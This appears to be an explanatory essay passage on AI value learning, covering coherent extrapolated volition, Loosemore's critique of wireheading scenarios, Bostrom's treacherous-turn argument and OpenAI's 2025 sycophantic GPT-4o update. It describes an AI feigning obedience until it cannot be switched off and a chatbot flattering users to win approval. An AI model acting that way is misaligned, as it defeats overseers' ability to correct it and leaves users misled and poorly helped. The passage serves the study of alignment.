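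Even if an AI can learn what people value, its designers still have to decide when it should ask them, because an AI that keeps learning from people after it has acted on them can change the people it learns from. Hibbard's rule deals with that problem and can be combined with different ways of learning. With any of these, the AI may still learn the wrong thing. In a proposal by Dewey, for example, an AI starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and gives more weight to those that fit what it observes. Yampolskiy raises the concern that such an AI might end up valuing something undesirable.

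Yudkowsky proposed a different standard in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on the wants they would share. According to Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, Bostrom similarly suggests that the AI should adopt the values we would choose for it if we had its intelligence. If in doubt, it should make an educated guess or shut itself down in a controlled way.

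This leaves far more room for moral growth than Hibbard's original rule, since people who knew more in 1800 might well have rejected slavery. But the AI's estimate is harder to check. If it reports that wiser versions of ourselves would want something we now find appalling, we have little evidence beyond its word, a problem the magazine also points out.

The result also depends on what counts as knowing more. Wei Dai's point about ice cream applies here, because a fully informed Judith would presumably know how permanent pleasure feels. If she can learn that only by experiencing it, the experience might change what she wants, and the AI would then be consulting a woman whose values it had replaced. If the AI leaves the experience out, she is judging something she doesn't fully understand. Whoever chooses the extrapolation method therefore still has to decide whether to consult Judith as she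 is before the implant or after it, and she is less likely to notice that they have made this choice for her.

### Whether a clever AI would know better

Loosemore thinks all these stories contradict themselves. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people so that they are "happiest when sitting quietly in jars" than to build a utopia. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent when it suggests the same thing. Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006, when Yudkowsky suggested that an AI trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard replied that an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

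Loosemore traces the mistake to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The stories assume an AI that can't consider that its reasoning went wrong. But a very intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be off, and that it sometimes has to cut its calculations short. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine drip results from a design error, it has excellent evidence that they are right, so the story works only if the machine doesn't care.

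He also doubts that anyone will build such a machine. The stories assume a logical system with explicit goals and a number to maximise, and he notes that no system of this type had come close to general intelligence. He prefers a design in which a large number of weak constraints adjust to one another, so that no single badly written goal can control the whole system. He cites the roughly seven billion human beings as working examples. He predicts that a badly designed logical AI would detect the contradiction in its own design and change it. In the 2014 paper he says the AI would make itself safe, but in a version for LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

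The main reply is that an AI can understand an aim without having it. A tax lawyer may know better than anyone what parliament meant a law to do, and use that knowledge to find a loophole. She hasn't misread the law, so explaining its purpose to her wouldn't change what she does. Bostrom makes the same point about the AI in a passage that IEET quotes. The AI may well understand that the programmers didn't mean it to use electrodes. But its goal is to make people happy, so it would take their intentions into account only when that serves this goal, for instance by seeming obedient until nobody can switch it off.

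An AI that says "I don't care" does not contradict itself, because it need not believe that its reasoning is infallible. It can accept that its programmers made an error and still act on the goal they gave it. Learning that a goal was a mistake matters only to a system that already aims to do what its programmers intended. An AI with that aim would treat the dopamine drip as a mistake and correct it. But someone has to give it that aim first, and the AI can't help with this until it is clever enough to help and inclined to do so.

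Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. Bostrom's examples are easiest to imagine with a typed-in goal, whereas developers train today's language models on human writing and human judgements. A model trained this way might absorb ordinary human aims as well as knowledge of them. Experiments could test how far this happens, but the idea of a treacherous turn makes them hard to interpret, because good behaviour proves little if an AI could be hiding its aims. IEET warns that this assumption has a significant drawback, since it weakens the ordinary way of learning whether a machine is safe.

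### The chatbot that agreed too much

Training on human judgements has a similar problem, because people may approve of things that don't help them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse, and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

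OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so their feedback probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

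OpenAI had only weak warning signs before release. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had set up a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

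OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within a week of withdrawing the update. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It also doesn't report whether the update changed what users believed or wanted. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed the episode after an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such cases are worrying, but they can't show how common the harm is.

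Suppose Judith asks the sycophantic model to review her letter to the water company. It tells her the letter is superb, and she is delighted and presses thumbs-up. But the letter is rambling, and the company ignores it. The model has earned her approval without providing the help that approval was supposed to indicate, much as the AI with the electrodes produces happiness without improving anyone's life. Judith also has a mild form of induced conviction, since she believes her campaign is going well when it isn't.

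The update is somewhere between cheating on a test and tampering with the measurement. The sycophantic model is like a student who charms the examiner. The user's approval is the measure, so anything that sways the user's judgement also distorts it.

The differences from wireheading are just as large. The model acted on people only through words, which they could doubt or ignore. Judith can show her letter to a friend, and she will find out the truth when the water company fails to reply. Nobody felt anything like permanent pleasure, and some of the responses OpenAI describes, such as those that fuelled anger, may not have been pleasant. So the training had favoured approval, which is not the same as happiness. The episode also doesn't show that the model planned to manipulate anyone, just as Llama's inflated grades didn't show that it wanted reward.

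GPT-4o also didn't have to change what users wanted in order to please them. It could please Judith by misjudging her letter, without changing her wish for clean water. But if a model talked to her every day for years, praised her whenever she wrote about her own feelings, and was lukewarm when she wrote about pipes, she might gradually lose interest in the campaign. The GPT-4o episode was far too short to test this.

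OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with the letter, because Judith will be less satisfied once she gets no reply. It would help much less against a system that could change what satisfies her, because if she stopped caring about the pipes, she could be satisfied for the rest of her life. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when other metrics are good. Those checks are a better safeguard than user satisfaction, short-term or long-term, because they don't depend entirely on whether users are pleased.
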